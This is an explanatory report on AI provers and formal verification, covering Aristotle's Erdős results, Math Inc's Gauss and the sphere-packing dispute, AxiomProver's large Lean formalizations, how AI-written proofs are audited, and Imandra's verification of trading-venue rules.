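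The problem is about sums of powers. Choose different whole numbers, each at least 3, as bases d₁, ..., dᵣ. They must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 20 = 16 + 3 + 1.

The difficulty depends on whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base supplies a 1, and bases 3, 4 and 7 together give 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, then settles the question. It says that if an infinite list of positive integers in increasing order, with repeats allowed, starts with 1, and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all earlier numbers, then every positive integer is a sum of entries in the list.

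To see that the criterion applies, let D be the next number in the list. For a base d, the powers already in the list are 1, d, ..., dᵐ⁻¹, which add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). The power dᵐ has not appeared yet, so it is at least D, and this sum is at least (D − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up over all bases gives at least

(D − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1)] ≥ D − 1,

which is what the criterion requires. The answer is yes, and it holds for all positive integers, not only large ones.

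If the powers start at d¹ instead, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees only that the earlier numbers add up to at least D − 4, so the criterion no longer applies. Some small numbers, such as 5, have no such sum, and the question is whether these exceptions eventually stop. This version also requires that the bases not all share a common factor, because if every base were even, for example, every sum would be even.

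This harder version, with powers starting at any exponent k ≥ 1, comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996), which proved it for 3, 4 and 7. In 1997 Erdős, writing alone, asked a version that left out the condition on common factors. According to *Problem #124*, a copy of the website's entry, it is unclear whether he meant the powers to start at d⁰ or d¹. Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, concluded that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed this made the problem easy until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it.

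Aristotle proved the version with d⁰. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a library of conjectures in Lean, now states the two versions as separate theorems. The easy one uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0`, and the hard one uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k`, where k is not 0 and the bases have no common factor. In May 2026 the library credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easy version and still listed the hard one as a conjecture.

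Lean confirmed that the easy theorem follows from its axioms, but it could not check whether this was the question the 1996 authors cared about, or whether the result was new or difficult. Kevin Buzzard raised the first two points within an hour, in a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened as *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that the question was about as hard as a competition problem. Bloom thought it might have appeared in a competition, and so in Aristotle's training data, and saw nothing in the proof that was relevant to the harder version.

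The formal statement matched what Erdős had written in 1997, so translating it back into English and comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Searching for counterexamples would not have helped either, because the easy version is true. To notice the error, a reader had to know the 1996 paper or recognize that the statement was suspiciously easy.

### Later Erdős problems

Aristotle solved problem 481 within days. In the same discussion, Bloom placed both solved problems at the easy end of the list and expected the AI of that time to fail on almost all the others.

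People have also combined Aristotle with general-purpose models. For problem 367, a mathematician got a proof of a key identity from Google's Gemini Deep Think and spent half an hour simplifying it by hand. Alexeev then used Aristotle to complete a Lean version in two to three hours. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

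In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. The proof shows that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples a, b, n satisfy this condition with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

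The Lean statement also requires a and b each to be larger than a fixed fraction of n. Without this condition, Lean would accept a proof that sets a = n, where the claim is only that n!b! divides itself.

"Autonomously" describes how Aristotle found the proof, but people did much of the work around it. Sothanaphan turned the Lean code into readable mathematics, and in the acknowledgements credits one person with the literature search and Alexeev with running Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Tao also observed that the argument proves more than the theorem states.

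Harmonic launched a free "Aristotle Agent" in March 2026, according to aiwereld.nl's *Harmonic lanceert gratis autonome wiskunde AI Aristotle Agent lost complexe problemen op* (2026). TheHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 35,600-line Lean project in which Aristotle played a small part. People wrote nearly all of the code, but one late addition contains code from Aristotle that its human author then edited.

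Other systems now do similar work. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler program, which alternates between having a language model attempt a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. This suggests that an elaborate search like Aristotle's may do more to reduce costs than to extend what AI can prove.

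Counts of solved problems also depend heavily on which problems people choose. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems still open in August 2026, favoring interesting and difficult ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them in Lean with a budget of $300 per problem.

### Does Aristotle eliminate hallucinations?

In its July 2025 publicity, Harmonic wrote that its technology "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". It repeated the claim about eliminating hallucinations for the Olympiad result in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*.

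If a person supplies the formal statement, the claim is close to true for the finished proof. The language models inside Aristotle still produce false statements, such as the one about decreasing sequences, but Lean rejects any proof that depends on them. The remaining risk is a flaw in the checker, like the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments Aristotle writes alongside its code, because Lean ignores them.

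If the user types a question in plain English, a language model also has to write the formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check that step. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested this kind of translation on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. The AIProver system produced a translation with the right meaning in 36.7% of cases, given four attempts each, and outperformed Aristotle. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 41.9% without AIProver. These results show that translation is still a weak point even when a system is given the full informal proof, but they don't measure how often a finished proof from Aristotle has the wrong meaning, because missing or incomplete proofs also counted as failures.

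A user who asks in English can skip the proof but still has to read the theorem, every definition it uses that isn't from a trusted library, and Lean's list of axioms. A user who doesn't read Lean needs an expert to do this or has to trust another language model to translate the Lean back into English. For an open problem, the user also has to check the original source and the literature, as Buzzard asked people to do for problem 124.

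## What do Axiom and Math Inc do, and how well does automatic formalization work?

Like their competitor Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc build AI systems that write Lean. These systems can look for proofs of unproved statements, as Harmonic's Aristotle did for some Erdős problems, or translate published proofs into Lean, which is called formalization. Math Inc's system, Gauss, mostly translates published proofs, while Axiom's system, AxiomProver, has done both.

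Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two goals for automatic formalization. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the AI can use the written proof as a guide to finding any proof that Lean accepts. This confirms the theorem but not the written proof, because the AI may have repaired or replaced a faulty step. The harder goal is to translate a whole text so that every definition, theorem and argument keeps its meaning.

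Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every possible case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good translations of ordinary papers. They also give practical examples of mismatches. For instance, they find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof.

### How a long proof becomes Lean code

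Published proofs leave out much of what Lean needs. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto gives the example of a theorem that took 39 definitions and lemmas to formalize, although the whole paper it came from contained only 19. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, Shafto manages a program that supports Math Inc.

Large projects therefore usually start from a blueprint, a document that splits the proof into small lemmas and records which lemmas depend on which. Lemmas that don't depend on any others need only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. People or AI agents can work on separate lemmas at the same time, since the proof of each lemma can assume the lemmas it depends on before anyone has proved them.

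Sometimes Mathlib lacks the concepts in a lemma, and somebody has to define them and prove their basic properties first. This seems to be the hardest part for AI. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote and audited the formal statements, and the models received the informal proofs. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

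Lemmas can also go wrong in translation. In a Lean forum thread about Gauss, Jason Rute gave the toy example "1/2 < 1". By default, Lean treats these as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the lemma becomes 0 < 1. Lean accepts it, but a later step that needs the fraction one half can't use it. Auguste Poiroux, who works at Math Inc, confirmed in the same thread that Gauss had mistranslated lemmas a few times (Poiroux, 2025, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*). Poiroux said that the agent sometimes skipped these lemmas later and sometimes used them, and that people had to step in when one was unprovable.

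Once the main theorem compiles, the code still needs refactoring, which means removing duplicates, shortening proofs and replacing special cases with general lemmas that other projects can use.

### Math Inc's prime number theorem and sphere packings

| Theorem | What people supplied | Gauss's time | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem (2025) | A detailed blueprint, which they revised along the way, and files from an earlier project | 3 weeks | About 25,000 lines |
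| Sphere packing in dimension 8 (2026) | A blueprint, the key definitions and about 20,000 lines of Lean | 5 days | 80,000 lines in total, later cut to 60,000 |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24 (2026) | The original paper | 2 weeks | About 120,000 lines |

The prime number theorem is the result that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x, and its strong version bounds the error more tightly. Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that the Lean code for the strong version contains over 1,000 theorems and definitions, including key results in complex analysis that had been missing from Lean.

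Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had led a volunteer project on the prime number theorem for about 18 months. Comparing that with Gauss's three weeks overstates Gauss's advantage. Rute pointed out that many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went, and that experts had formalized the theorem faster in other proof assistants. Math Inc also adapted three files from the volunteers' project. Its staff wrote the blueprint, and when Gauss got stuck on a step, they broke it into smaller ones. One mathematician in the thread said that many of the resulting lemmas were so basic that an ordinary proof would have left them implicit.

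Gauss had less help with sphere packing. The problem asks how densely identical balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8, using a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had found in 2003. Take a suitably smooth function f, not zero everywhere, with f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least 1 away from the origin. Suppose that its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, is never negative. Then

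density ≤ f(0)/f̂(0) × volume of a ball of diameter 1.

Every such function gives an upper limit on density. Viazovska found one whose limit is exactly π⁴/384, about 25%. An arrangement called the E₈ lattice reaches this density, so no arrangement can be denser.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began formalizing the proof in 2024, and several others joined them. By the time Gauss took over, the team had defined packings and density, stated the main theorem, constructed Viazovska's function in Lean and developed much of the theory behind it. The function combines two parts, a and b. The team had not yet proved that the Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. That argument needed integrals along awkwardly shaped paths, which Mathlib could not yet handle. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues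 (2026) credit Gauss with completing the argument.

In Hariharan's forum thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Poiroux said that Math Inc had neither adjusted the blueprint nor given Gauss mathematical hints. Team member Chris Birkbeck thought that humans had written all the key definitions. He used an AI tool to list 161 new definitions from Gauss, and most looked minor.

The dimension 24 proof is therefore better evidence of what Gauss can do by itself, although it builds on the dimension 8 proof. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* reports that Gauss worked from the paper and looked up other literature when needed. The code for both dimensions peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss then cut it to about 200,000.

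### The dispute over dimension 8

The human team had welcomed AI companies. Math Inc contacted the team in the fall of 2025 with proofs of 30 missing steps, including a version of an integral that had held the team up for months. It contributed some of these proofs and then stopped writing. According to the Sphere Packing Project's history, the team assumed the company had lost interest. On January 30, 2026, Math Inc's chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

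The team had worked on the proof for two years and had set aside part of the remaining work for a student's thesis. "It was our project," Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) repeats a colleague's term, "drive-by proving", and describes two worries. Math Inc might take credit for work that rested on the team's planning and code. It might also declare the project done, leaving nobody a reason to turn the code into something other people could use. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral advisor, so he is not a neutral observer.

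Poiroux replied that Math Inc was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time. The company had then used the dimension 8 proof as a test and was surprised by the complete result. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," Poiroux told Scientific American. Math Inc made a joint announcement with the team, credited the team's blueprint and code, and promised to help clean up what Gauss had written.

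Cleaning up the proof was harder than generating it. Hariharan, Poiroux and colleagues report that Gauss wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long and separately proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. It repeated the same patterns where a person would have written one reusable lemma, and it proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. By October 2026 the team had given up on the code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that Math Inc "tried to hijack" the project, and that discarding Gauss's code and redoing the work, still with a lot of help from AI, turned out to be better than repairing it.

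Gauss produced a complete proof of Viazovska's theorem that Lean accepts, which is what Math Inc set out to do. But nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, and the code did little to help the team with its goals of understanding the mathematics better and building a library for later work.

Formalization is more useful when a proof is in doubt. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct. People took about a year and a half to complete it.

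Jared Duker Lichtman of Math Inc has since called for a "Mathematics Autoformalization Project". Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, endorses the idea and wants the project to cover all known mathematics. Avigad and colleagues share that goal but don't want to rush, because they fear that companies will spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses.

### AxiomProver on competition and research problems

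The Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems in two three-hour sessions. For the December 2025 contest, an official proctor sent Axiom the problems after each session began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved all 12 in Lean, eight before the exam ended and four in the following days. Only the first eight are comparable to a contestant's score. Even for those, the timing was slightly generous, since Axiom's public code lists 185 minutes for the second problem and contestants get 180 for a whole session. The proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and is 652 lines long.

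Open problems are a better test of research ability. The Biggish's *Axiom's AI solves four unsolved math problems, turns conjectures into theorems* lists among the solved problems a five-year-old conjecture by Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, and Fel's conjecture, whose proof involves formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan's notebooks. For Fel's conjecture, Axiom gave AxiomProver a description of the problem, the instruction "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean", and the version of Lean to use, according to eWeek's *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*.

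In another case, AxiomProver had to find the answer as well as the proof. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) concerns building numbers digit by digit while keeping them square-free, meaning that no square above 1 divides them. Given a description of the problem for every number base, AxiomProver returned a formula and a proof that the formula is correct.

People still choose the problems, describe them and write the papers. For *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), Axiom picked a theorem it thought Mathlib could already support. That is a sensible way to choose, but it means a list of successes can't show how AxiomProver would do on a typical open problem. In *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), from November, AxiomProver had a supporting role. People wrote the paper without AI, and an appendix by Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of Axiom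 describes three related tasks they gave the system as a test.

Axiom told Axios that five journals have accepted papers that pair a human-written article with a Lean proof by AxiomProver (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*). The human-written article explains the result to mathematicians, and the Lean files let them check it.

AxiomProver produces two files, one with the formal statement and one with the proof. A reader can paste both into AXLE, a free checking service that Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) built at Axiom. AXLE checks that the proof file proves the formal statement and hasn't changed any definitions. This check is weaker than the comparator check that Lean's developers recommend, in which a trusted person writes the statement. AxiomProver writes both files, so a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

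### A proof of 43 million lines

In the fall of 2026, Axiom turned to translation on a much larger scale. Its main target was the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

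Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), AxiomProver split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint the agents began with, which was drawn from 139 papers and books.

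The classification needed checking more than sphere packing did. Mathematicians had announced it as complete in 1983, but it had a gap that wasn't filled until 2004, and filling it took 1,221 pages. Axiom found many minor errors and 34 further places where its proof had to depart substantially from the published one. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, concludes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Huxiu reports that a 1986 argument relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and closed the gap with a new theorem.

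This is the strongest argument so far for automatic formalization. The exercise found an error in a proof that mathematicians had relied on for 40 years, and the repair required new mathematics. It also illustrates the distinction Bastounis and colleagues draw, because Lean confirmed the theorem but showed that part of the written proof was wrong.

A week later Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the 16 million lines of Lean as a library whose definitions and theorems later proofs can import. If mathematicians do build on the library, that would answer the criticism of Gauss's code.

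### How to audit code that nobody can read

Large translations no longer require a specialist company. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports formalizing a 145-page paper with collaborators in about 36 hours, which produced 270,000 lines of code. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts that mathematicians can use on their own papers. Few authors will read 270,000 lines, and they don't need to if Lean has checked the proof, so an audit concentrates on what Lean can't check.

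The auditor starts by comparing the formal statement with the source. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard shows how a short statement can mislead. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that only requires a, b and c to be natural numbers is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles in Lean, but any attempted proof of it would fail to compile.

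Sometimes the code proves a different result from the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026 where the code doesn't state that theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Next, the auditor reads the definitions behind the statement. For sphere packing this was manageable, because the human team had written the key definitions and only had to confirm that Gauss hadn't altered them. The classification is much harder to audit because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, including those of most of the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

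Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom had defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and nobody could prove it. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem weaker and still provable, so somebody should still read the 5,600 lines.

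The auditor also has to run the code. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. Axiom's proof of the classification is more than three times as long.

Finally, the auditor looks for hidden assumptions and tricks. The Sphere Packing Project's maintainers looked for code that might manipulate Lean itself and confirmed that Gauss's proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also had an engineer inspect the code by hand and ran lean4checker, a program that rechecks compiled proofs with Lean's kernel.

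AI can do part, but not yet all, of the comparison with the source. In the test of 771 theorems and proofs described earlier, Ganesh also gave the coding agent Claude Code access to AIProver, which checks translations for meaning and reports errors, and the share of correct results rose from 41.9% to 79.8%. About one in five were still unfinished or wrong, and a library like the Stacks Project contains thousands of statements. Axiom has linked each of its Lean declarations to the matching passage in the original, so mathematicians can at least check a declaration before using it.

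## What does Imandra verify for stock exchanges and software teams?

Imandra verifies software that companies already run, most of it in finance. Its founders are Grant Passmore, who studied automated reasoning at Edinburgh, and Denis Ignatovich, who ran a trading desk at Deutsche Bank. OCaml's *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning* describes the problem they set out to solve. Banks specified their trading algorithms in informal PDF documents, which were prone to ambiguity and human error, and programmers had to turn these documents into complex code.

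Mistakes at either stage can be expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $400 million through a software fault (Passmore, 2024, *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*). The exchange operators BATS and Direct Edge paid $14 million to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over misleading descriptions of how their systems behaved.

### A ranking that goes in circles

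In 2015 the company, then called Aesthetic Integration, analyzed a dark pool belonging to the Swiss bank UBS. A dark pool is a private trading venue that doesn't display orders before they trade. The SEC had fined UBS $14 million over the pool's fairness. The analysis won a UBS competition with 620 entrants.

UBS had described its ranking rules in a public filing. Better prices came first. At the same price, earlier orders came first, and if the times also matched, a firm order beat a conditional one, which its sender must confirm before it can trade. But when both orders were conditional, the larger one came first. Now take three buy orders at the same price:

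- A is a firm order from 10:00:01.
- B is a conditional order for 300 shares, also from 10:00:01.
- C is a conditional order for 200 shares from 10:00:00.

A beats B because it is firm, B beats C because it is larger, and C beats A because it is earlier, so the rules give no consistent queue. This example simplifies the counterexample in Imandra's public notebook, which includes an unrealistic negative market price. The cycle doesn't depend on that price.

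Imandra worked only from its own reading of the prose in UBS's filing. It found a flaw in the rules as UBS described them, which may or may not have been in the code UBS ran.

### How ImandraX searches for a proof

Imandra (2025) announced ImandraX, the current version of its reasoning engine, in February 2025. Users write models in a language based on OCaml, a programming language that some financial firms use. The models use only OCaml's "pure" functions, which compute a result from their inputs alone and change nothing else. Users model a trading venue as a function that takes the venue's current state and an incoming message and returns the new state. Imandra has given every construct in the language a mathematical meaning, so the same code is both a runnable program and a formal model.

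The user then writes a verification goal, a function that should return true for every input. For the dark pool, the goal was that if order X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, then X ranks above Z.

Goals about lists or loops are harder, because a list can have any length. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) explains how an earlier version of the engine handled them. The language expresses loops as functions that call themselves. The engine expands these calls one at a time and passes the result to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for an input that breaks the goal without reaching an unexpanded call. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it finds none, and its reasoning didn't depend on the unexpanded calls, the goal holds for every input. Otherwise the engine expands another call and tries again, up to a limit.

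When the goal is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original, 25 such steps find no counterexample but leave longer lists unchecked. The engine can then try induction. It proves that the property holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for one list, it still holds after adding an element. Together, the two proofs cover lists of every length.

Passmore and colleagues almost always run the bounded search first, because early versions of real models and goals tend to be wrong. They attempt induction only once the search stops finding counterexamples. The user can run each counterexample through the model to see what happened, then correct the model or the goal.

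### Splitting all inputs into regions

Engineers often want to know the different ways a system can behave, rather than get a yes or no on a single verification goal. Region decomposition shows this by splitting a function's inputs into finitely many regions. According to Imandra's documentation, each region has a list of constraints on the inputs and one formula that gives the output whenever those constraints hold. In the basic form, the regions don't overlap and together cover every input.

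Take an invented venue that charges £5 for trades below £10,000, 0.05% of the value from £10,000, and 0.04% from £100,000. For a trade worth n pounds, the two thresholds give three regions, and the engine can supply a sample input for each:

| Constraints | Fee | Sample test |
|---|---|---|
| n < 10,000 | £5 | £4,000 costs £5 |
| 10,000 ≤ n < 100,000 | 0.05% of n | £20,000 costs £10 |
| n ≥ 100,000 | 0.04% of n | £250,000 costs £100 |

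Under these fees, a trade of £99,999 costs almost £50, but a trade of £100,000 costs £40. If the venue's managers had set the goal "a larger trade never costs less", the engine would have returned a pair like this as a counterexample.

Real trading rules produce many more regions. Imandra's *Region Decomposition* applies the method to part of the pricing rules of the Swiss exchange SIX. Two of the resulting regions differ in a single comparison, which changes the trade price from that of the second sell order to the exchange's reference price. Users can limit the analysis to inputs they care about, or tell the engine to treat a helper function as a single unit. In one of Imandra's examples, treating a date comparison this way cuts the number of regions from 14 to two.

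Tests that cover every region can miss a fault at a threshold, like the refund program's error at exactly 300 minutes. If the venue's programmer applied the 0.04% rate only above £100,000, all three tests in the table would still pass. The regions show where the thresholds are, so a careful tester would add cases on each side of them.

### From the model to the exchange

Imandra sells this analysis to exchanges as Imandra Markets. It builds a formal model of the venue, called a "digital twin". In Best Execution's *Imandra’s ‘digital twin’ exchange solution allows firms to test resilience*, the company's strategy chief, Paul Brennan, says Imandra typically proves that the model has all the behaviors described in the exchange's rulebook. It then uses the model to generate tests, runs them on the exchange's own test system and works with the client to investigate any discrepancies. Once set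 up, the process runs daily. Imandra also offers an auditor that compares every outcome of the live system with the model.

The proof therefore covers the rules as modeled, and testing and auditing check the exchange's code against them. This is sensible, since few exchanges would rewrite a fast trading system to make it provable. But the tests cover only a sample of cases, and the auditor detects a deviation only after it has happened. World Federation of Exchanges' *Imandra* (2026), a profile on the trade body's website, calls the areas Imandra has verified "error-free", which is more than this process can establish.

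Imandra's best-known statistic is its claim, in a press release of February 22, 2024, that its product "supervises exchange technology responsible for approximately 25% of all European equities trading" (Imandra, 2024). The release doesn't name any exchange or explain how Imandra calculated the figure. Best Execution attributed the figure to the company, and the World Federation of Exchanges profile gives it as "almost 25%".

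The 25% measures how much trading passes through systems that Imandra supervises. It doesn't measure how much of their code anyone has verified.

### CodeLogician and the translated model

Imandra's specialists used to write most formal models by hand, which limited the market to customers with a lot at stake. In March 2025, the company launched CodeLogician, which uses a language model to write the formal model from a program's source code (Imandra, 2025). It first supported Python, and the company planned to add Java and COBOL.

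CodeLogician is part of Imandra's "Reasoning-as-a-Service", in which customers rent access to the reasoning engine. A developer or an AI coding assistant sends a model and a question to Imandra's servers and gets back a proof, a counterexample or a list of regions. The assistant can then use the answer to correct the code.

*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation in which the language model rewrites loops as functions that call themselves and makes any hidden state an explicit input and output. If the program calls a function from an outside library, the translator can leave that function "opaque", specifying the type of value it returns but not how it behaves. Users can add assumptions about the function, and any proof that uses them then depends on them. If ImandraX rejects the translated model, for instance because of inconsistent types, the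 language model revises it or prompts a person for help.

The proof applies to the translated model, not the Python program. Lin and colleagues count a translation as correct if it gives the same outputs as the program for the same inputs, at the chosen level of detail, but they describe no proof that translations meet this standard. Instead, CodeLogician lists the model's regions for people to inspect and generates a Python test from each region that developers can run on the original program.

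These tests have the weakness described above. In one example, standard customers get a discount on orders above 100. Lin and colleagues print two tests for these customers, with order amounts of 0 and 101. A program that mistakenly gave the discount at exactly 100 would pass both.

### Three case studies from London trading and clearing

Lin and colleagues report three case studies, which also show how much depends on choosing the right goal.

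Some orders on the London Stock Exchange expire at a set time. If that time falls during an auction, the exchange's rules delay the expiry until the auction ends so that the order can take part. Imandra wrote an extended version of these rules in Python. One part of the code postpones the order's expiry to one clock tick after the auction's scheduled end. Another part extends the auction if certain orders remain unfilled.

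The verification goal was that an auction never finishes in the same tick as an order expires. CodeLogician found a counterexample. The auction is scheduled to end at tick 2700, so the code postpones the order's expiry to 2701. A one-tick extension then moves the auction's end to 2701 too. The program handles expiry first, so the order is removed just before the auction it should have been included in.

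The bug comes from an interaction between two features that each look reasonable, and a tester could easily miss it. But it is in Imandra's version, not in the exchange's system. The goal is also narrower than the exchange's rule. With a five-tick extension, the same order would expire at 2701 and the auction would finish at 2705. This breaches the rule more clearly, but it satisfies the goal because the two events happen in different ticks. A programmer who fixed only what the goal forbids could leave this worse fault in place.

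**Trading fees.** The second study models the exchange's price list. CodeLogician proved that an order that must trade immediately or be canceled costs exactly one penny more than an otherwise identical order that stays open for the day. It also proved that the fee is zero when the rate and the minimum charge are both zero. Lin and colleagues say this protects traders from charges caused by floating-point errors, which are small rounding errors in computer arithmetic. But the proof uses Imandra's "real" numbers, which the UBS notebook shows as exact fractions, so it doesn't cover rounding. The conclusion is probably still right, because zero times any ordinary floating-point number is zero.

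Region decomposition found six regions in the fee function and the trade sizes at which the minimum charge stops applying. At a rate of 0.45 basis points (0.0045%) with an 11p minimum, that size is £2,444.44, and smaller trades cost more than the advertised rate. An 11p charge on a £1,000 trade is 1.1 basis points, about 2.4 times the advertised rate, but Lin and colleagues give it as 11 basis points, or 24 times the rate. The engine's results don't prevent errors in the text that people or language models write about them.

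**Netting.** The third study concerns a program that replaces many payments within a group with one net amount for each participant. The net amounts should add up to zero, and netting should not increase anyone's exposure. Lin and colleagues report that floating-point rounding violates the zero-sum requirement. For example, if A pays B 0.1 and C 0.2, the three computed net amounts add up to about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Switching to decimal arithmetic fixes this.

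They also report that the program accepts negative payments, which break the second rule. Their counterexample is a payment of −10,834 in which the payer and receiver have the same blank name. The full program in their appendix already rejects both negative payments and payments to oneself.

The formula for the second rule has a more basic problem. It requires the sum of all net amounts, ignoring signs, to be no larger than the sum of all payments. If A makes the only payment, £100 to B, the net amounts are −£100 and +£100. Ignoring signs, they total £200, but the payments total only £100. The formula therefore fails for a single legitimate payment that increases nobody's exposure. Lin and colleagues report proving the second rule for the corrected program, but they can't have proved this formula for a program that nets payments correctly.

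### A benchmark with a built-in perfect score

Lin and colleagues also tested how well language models reason about code without CodeLogician. They wrote 50 Python programs modeled on real systems, such as internet routing, options trading and nuclear reactor safety, and three questions about each. Five models from 2025 answered by reading the code: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Four smaller language models then graded the answers from 0 to 1 on seven measures.

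| Measure | What it rewards | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| State space estimation | Giving the right number of scenarios | 0.186 |
| Coverage completeness | Finding a large share of the scenarios | 0.490 |
| Edge case detection | Finding unusual cases | 0.597 |
| Outcome precision | Stating exact conditions instead of vague ones | 0.613 |
| Direction accuracy | Reaching the right conclusion | 0.635 |
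| Decision boundary clarity | Finding the exact thresholds | 0.695 |
| Control flow understanding | Following branches and overrides | 0.746 |

The models' overall averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.60. Lin and colleagues compare this with a perfect score for models that use CodeLogician, and conclude that it closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points. (The best average, 0.601 for Claude Opus 4.5, leaves a gap of 40.)

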